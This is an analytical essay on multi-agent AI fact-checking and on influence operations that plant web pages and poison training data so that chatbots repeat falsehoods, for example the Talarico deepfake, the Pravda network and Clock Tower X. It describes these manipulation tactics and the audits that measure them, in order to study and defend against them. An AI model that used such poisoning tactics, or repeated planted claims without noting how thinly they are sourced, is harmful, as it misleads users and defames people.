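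Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't prevent all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. *The Six Sigma Agent* takes this as a reason to add more agents and require a consensus. That may help when one agent makes a random error, but it won't catch correlated errors.

### When a team is worth having

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and task. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a program joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator, and a decentralised team consists of peers who debate. The table shows how much the teams' average scores differed from the single agent's.

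| Task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The average change across all tasks and structures was −0.3 per cent. Teams did well on financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. They did badly at planning because each step depended on the one before, so extra agents mostly hindered the work.

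Web research is the closest of these tasks to fact-checking, and even the best structure raised the score by only about three percentage points. A team would probably help more with a claim about a company's profits, layoffs and lawsuits, which agents can research separately, than with a claim about the date of Barrett's confirmation.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same budget for reasoning tokens, but their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that decentralised teams used almost three times as many tokens in total as single agents. The results may therefore slightly overstate how well the teams perform.

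Their most quoted figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' activity, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The independent teams also did not vote, so their poor results provide little evidence about voting.

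Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on two benchmarks. But they calculated it partly from the effect of adding agents, which was not distinguishable from zero. The statistical interaction behind it was also no longer significant when they allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. The threshold is a reasonable starting point, but a newsroom should test its own system before relying on it.

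Later studies mostly support the broader finding that teams don't automatically do better than single agents. In *TeamBench*, full teams beat single agents by an insignificant 0.5 points on average. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that teams of three agents running on one model scored 68 to 73 per cent on a benchmark, which it describes as paying for three calls to get the accuracy of one. A team with a different model in each role scored 83.8 per cent. But mixing models doesn't reliably help. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points below teams made up of the strongest model.

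### The reviewer and the unanimous verdict

An editor with limited time might review only the claims on which the agents disagree. How well this works depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. In Kohli's main test of 1,000 items, the panel was wrong on 280, including 29 of the 319 on which it was unanimous. An editor who reviewed the 681 split votes would see the other 251 errors, about 90% of the total, but would have to check about two-thirds of the items.

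The same policy would fail badly with the five checkers who copy one answer in 60 per cent of cases. They would get about 143 of 1,000 claims wrong, 120 of them unanimously, so the editor would see only the other 23 mistakes. The majority answer would be more likely to be right after a split vote than after a unanimous one, because a split would mean that the checkers hadn't copied. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting method by testing it on examples with trusted answers. The test would also show an editor which kind of checkers they have.

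Editors who do see the unanimous verdicts may still defer to them, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants often did with their AI advisers. The psychologist Solomon Asch found similar deference to human groups in the 1950s. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that his participants, given a simple visual test, went along with a unanimous but obviously wrong group about 32 per cent of the time, and about 5.5 per cent of the time when they had a single ally.

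People do not always conform to machines. Sasaki and Inaba describe two versions of Asch's experiment with robots, and people conformed in only one of them. In a third study, children conformed but adults tended to resist. None of these experiments tested professional fact-checkers, who may be more sceptical than most people but also have more verdicts to get through.

DebateCV's Negative Debater opposes every claim, so it may be a poor ally for a reviewer who doubts the other agents' verdict. Reviewers would soon learn that it objects whatever the evidence, and might stop paying attention. It would be safer for reviewers to read the sources and record their own verdict before seeing the agents' votes. An editor could also add a random sample of unanimous verdicts to the review queue, without marking them, to estimate how often the agents all agree on a wrong verdict.

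## Content planted for AI systems to read

AI agents that check facts depend heavily on what their searches find. An influence operation can exploit this by publishing false pages for AI systems to read. These pages contain false evidence rather than commands like those in the prompt injections on Moltbook. A chatbot or search engine may repeat that evidence to people who never see the original pages.

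### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, an account on X posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. By the next morning, AI tools from Google and Microsoft were repeating the accusation. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how the videos spread on X. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes what the AI tools did, based on tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources.

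| Step | What happened | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| First post | An account opened in September posted both videos. It claimed to be in the US | X, which flagged that the account might be hiding its location |
| First shares | 15 accounts shared the post immediately | Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who flagged them as bots |
| Amplification | About 12 hours later, three large accounts shared one video in new posts | Researchers who had seen these accounts promote similar stories before |
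| Reach | One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours | Alethea, a threat intelligence company |
| Repetition by AI | Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim | NewsGuard |

Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson linked the videos to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz in 2024. Linvill found that accounts sharing the recent material had also shared the group's earlier videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). This is good evidence that the same network was involved, but weaker evidence of who gave the orders.

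People probably did much of the work. Linvill says that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. The first account had few followers, so the three large accounts may well have brought most of the views. One of them has solicited paid partnerships on X, but that does not prove anyone paid for these posts. There is also no public evidence that AI agents ran the 15 suspected bots.

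The last step is the hardest to trace. NewsGuard asked the tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Someone had, in a fake video, so a literally true answer could mislead by leaving out that the video was fake. AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results, cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Nobody seems to have established where each tool got the claim, or whether the tools would have repeated it without the three large accounts.

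Nobody has published how many people asked chatbots about Talarico and got a false answer, so the evidence doesn't establish the Council on Foreign Relations' argument that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a meme could. It is more plausible that an AI answer makes a claim seem more credible, because readers don't see the dubious account that first posted it. The Council acknowledges that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

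### Training data and live search

Planted text can reach an AI system's answers in two ways. The slower way is through training data. A developer's crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies the text. If the text passes the developer's filters, it becomes a tiny part of the data used to train the next model, which people may start using months later. The model can then repeat false claims from the text without citing any page, and taking the page down does not change what the model has learned.

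The second way is live search, which works while the user waits:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The system turns it into one or more search queries.
3. A search engine returns pages, perhaps including some published that morning.
4. The program copies parts of those pages into the model's prompt.
5. The model writes an answer from them, usually with links.

A false page can affect a chatbot's answers as soon as a search engine lists it, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. The Talarico answers almost certainly depended on live information, since a video posted on Tuesday could not have become part of a model's training by Wednesday morning. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that language models "absorbed" the content, which blurs the distinction between training and retrieving live information.

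According to a reader's comment on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, a journalist published an invented ranking of tech journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, a harmless stunt that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overview repeated within about 24 hours. The post's title, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), points to the slower route through training, but the timing again suggests live search.

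Training data could still be a worthwhile target for a patient operator. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* cites researchers at New York University, who found that corrupting 0.001 per cent of a model's training data could make it spread medical errors. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, that share is 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. A large propaganda network could publish that many in weeks. But that volume alone does not show that the method works on current chatbots. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and a network that writes about hundreds of subjects has far fewer articles on any one of them.

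### Sites with few human readers

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts that republish pro-Russian propaganda. It is not connected to the newspaper Pravda. Lawfare describes about 150 sites publishing tens of thousands of articles a week, and Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot* later reported nearly 300 sites.

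The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" were cautious about its purpose, writing of the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. A site that floods the web with articles might also be trying to rank well in ordinary searches or impress its funders.

Contracts and internal documents are better evidence of intent. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the firm Clock Tower X has a $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government. In the initial agreement, the firm's owner, Brad Parscale, promised websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, which suggests that people are not the intended audience but doesn't show whether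 chatbots changed their answers.

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions, seems to have had a similar idea. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents, reviewed by Bloomberg, about the agency's "Project 2026". The plan included Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think-tanks, all meant to influence search engines and AI systems. Commercial marketers offer related services. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes advertising for "AI Story Optimization", whose seller promises to map "every surface the models read", including Reddit threads.

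On 15 October 2026, CyberScoop reported on a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states. Researchers believe its operators were writing for AI crawlers. Local politics would suit this tactic because a state legislator may get so little coverage that a few false articles make up much of what a search finds.

Fake local news is older than chatbots, and operators can have reasons for making it other than getting AI systems to read it. Before the 2020 election, the Columbia Journalism Review found a network of 450 sites, including 189 that posed as local news in 10 states. Straight Arrow's *Cluster of AI news sites suddenly go dark* linked 21 sites in four countries to one man, who called them part of an abandoned "project". One of them, SoHo Weekly, published an article about a candidate for the New York State Assembly on the first day of early voting. The man pictured in it did not look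 like the candidate, whose campaign said he had never spoken to the reporter.

The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026) describes another, the South Florida Standard, which had fake journalists and published rewritten articles from real newsrooms. Neither investigation established that the owner was writing for AI systems. Researchers would need more specific evidence that a network is aimed at crawlers, such as instructions to its developers or pages that only machines could see. To show that the network had worked, they would need AI answers that used its claims.

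### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists. Suppose a false story claims that a small-town mayor secretly sold the reservoir. No newspaper has written that she didn't, because nobody had any reason to deny it. If a user asks why she sold it, the only pages that match the question may be the ones containing the invented story. Even a search engine that normally ranks reliable sources first has none to return.

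New falsehoods therefore create voids in reliable coverage. There was plenty of reliable reporting on Talarico, but little about an accusation invented hours earlier. The void closes when newsrooms investigate and search engines list their articles, but an operator who releases a video during early voting only needs the void to last a short time.

Voids also help to explain which falsehoods AI systems reject. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question that falsely assumed Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries. All the chatbots tested and Google's AI Overview corrected the error. Russia had shelled the monastery, a World Heritage Site, in June, so news organisations had had time to report the attack before NPR published the test in August.

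### Why audits of chatbots disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 falsehoods from the Pravda network, and about a third of the answers repeated the falsehood. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", according to The Daily Declaration (2025). Six chatbots accepted the false premise that he had, and one cited three articles from the network.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). The four chatbots tested repeated a falsehood in 5 per cent of their answers. They cited a site linked to the Kremlin in 8 per cent, and most of those answers warned that the source was unverified or disputed.

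NewsGuard's questions differed from those of Alyukov and colleagues. In its 2024 audit and again in 2025, NewsGuard put each falsehood to the chatbots in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed it was true, and a request to write disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues reused some of NewsGuard's published examples and added their own, from broad claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine to specific ones about NATO facilities in particular towns.

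The mix of questions can change the result a great deal. Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 5 per cent of its answers to neutral questions, 30 per cent to leading questions and 65 per cent to requests for disinformation. These numbers are invented. If an audit uses each style equally, the average is:

(5 + 30 + 65) ÷ 3 ≈ 33 per cent

If 90 per cent of real questions are neutral, 9 per cent are leading and 1 per cent are requests for disinformation, the same chatbot's rate is:

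0.90 × 5 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 65 ≈ 8 per cent

Both figures are correct, but only the second estimates what ordinary users would see. The requests for disinformation test whether a propagandist could use the chatbot to write it, which is a different danger.

Alyukov and colleagues also tried to distinguish grooming from data voids. If the Pravda network had changed the models broadly, its sites should have turned up in answers to both general and specific questions. They mostly appeared where mainstream coverage was thin, which fits a data void better. But the audit was small, and AI companies may have started filtering out the network's sites after the publicity about NewsGuard's results.

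The two explanations are also partly compatible. A void misleads people only if somebody fills it, and the Pravda network publishes on so many subjects that it will fill some by chance. The evidence seems to favour a modest version of the threat, in which planted pages affect AI answers about obscure or very new claims but seldom outweigh good reporting.

Later audits do not settle the rate. The table shows their headline results alongside those of NewsGuard's March 2025 audit and of Alyukov and colleagues. The August figure comes from The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), and the January figure comes from NewsGuard's *Reports*.

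| Audit | Systems tested | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 Pravda network falsehoods | About 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 chatbots | Broad and specific Kremlin-linked claims | 5% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 chatbots | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 AI tools | False claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
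| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Chatbots, AI summaries and search engines | 30 questions on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods | Chatbots debunked about 75% |

The last figure doesn't mean that chatbots repeated the other 25 per cent, because they can also answer vaguely or decline to judge. With only 30 questions, chance could also have affected the figure considerably. If the questions were a random sample, the 95 per cent range would be roughly 60 to 90 per cent.

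Unlike most audits, NPR's test compared AI products with ordinary search. It counted how often each product failed to challenge a falsehood in any way. Chatbots failed less often than lists of search results, and AI summaries failed more often. Summaries also reach more people. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of Americans use chatbots to get news, while 60 per cent read AI summaries of search results. Many people therefore get the weaker product without choosing to consult an AI system.

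Some recent findings concern citations or general accuracy, so they are not directly comparable. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) is about which sources chatbots use, and a chatbot can cite an outlet in order to contradict it. According to Decode39, NewsGuard recorded Claude citing Iranian state-affiliated media in one answer to a question about a pro-Iranian falsehood, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

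Chatbots make many mistakes about elections that nobody planted, so an error alone is not evidence of an operation. Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The higher figure, a 90 per cent failure rate, also includes answers marked down for bias or choice of sources.

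### When an AI answer becomes the evidence

An AI system can make a false claim look confirmed. An operator has a model write an article containing the claim, and a chatbot finds it and repeats the claim. Somebody then posts a screenshot of the answer as proof, and other sites report that the chatbot has confirmed the story. The next search finds the original article and the pages based on the chatbot's answer.

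A reader might see a post, two articles and an AI answer that all come from one made-up claim. This is a form of synthetic consensus, although some of the people spreading the claim may believe it. If several AI fact-checking agents search the same index, they could also all find the same planted pages and agree on the wrong answer.

Published reports on the Talarico case document only the early part of this loop. The AI tools repeated a claim from a fake video, but the reports do not show people quoting those answers to support the claim. Other X accounts reshared the large accounts' posts in replies to politicians and journalists, so the material for the next part was available. How often the whole loop happens is unknown.

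### What could make planting less effective

AI companies can rank sources with a good record above others. Evertune's *What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms* suggests that this may already happen for elections. About 86 per cent of the sources ChatGPT used for questions about the midterms were "earned" domains, mostly news sites, compared with 41 per cent across all of Evertune's prompts in July. But the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI adjusted the ranking, because Evertune tracks how AI systems describe brands, and news sites naturally write more about elections than about most products.

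Ranking is weakest in a data void, where there is no trusted page to put first. It also lets AI companies make editorial decisions that outsiders can hardly inspect. EU DisinfoLab describes a German study of 675 queries to five AI systems. The study criticised the lack of transparency about how the systems select news sources. A strict ranking could exclude a genuine new local newspaper along with the fake ones. The reference sites and think-tanks in Project 2026, meanwhile, were designed to look like the sources a ranking would favour.

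A chatbot can send people with practical questions to an official source. An expert quoted by Johnson in CyberScoop recommends linking voters to the website where they can register. A similar link would help someone find a polling station, but no official website lists false accusations against candidates.

Declining to answer is the better remedy for a void. According to NewsGuard, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero between August 2024 and August 2025. The share of answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18 to 35 per cent, and the share rejecting it rose from 51 to 65 per cent. It is as though, out of every 100 questions, the chatbots had started answering 31 they used to decline, and got 14 right and 17 wrong. The comparison suggests that declining to answer is quite valuable, but only tentatively, because the models and the falsehoods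 also changed over the year.

True scandals also begin with one or two sources, so if chatbots ignored every allegation until a major newspaper confirmed it, they would help politicians with something to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes a milder approach, in which chatbots tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced. In the Talarico case, a tool could have told users that it had found a video but no independent reporting to support it.

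In September, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft warned that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete". Their tools still repeated the claim a month later.

Provenance is a record of where material came from and how it changed. A signed record can show that a newsroom published a video and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the person in the video is telling the truth. Most genuine videos have no such record. Real names can also mislead. Another fake video linked to Storm-1516 used the name and photograph of a woman who had interned for Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. A search that confirmed her internship would have seemed to support an accusation that she never made.

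Provenance would be more useful if AI tools traced claims back to their earliest source and counted sources instead of pages. Eleven Pravda sites amplified a false claim that 450 Ukrainians died every month trying to cross the Tisza River into Hungary. Those sites should count as one source at most. The figure is also implausible, because Ukrainian officials reported 70 deaths on all of the country's borders in four years. For the Talarico video, the first source was an account about a month old that X had flagged for possibly hiding its location. A user who saw that information beside the AI tool's answer would have had good reason to doubt the answer.

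AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Software could have caught this error by comparing each statement with its cited page, which is simpler than determining who made the video. X's Community Writer already makes a similar comparison before it submits a note. This check would not catch a planted page that makes the false claim, so a tool would still need some way to judge the page itself.
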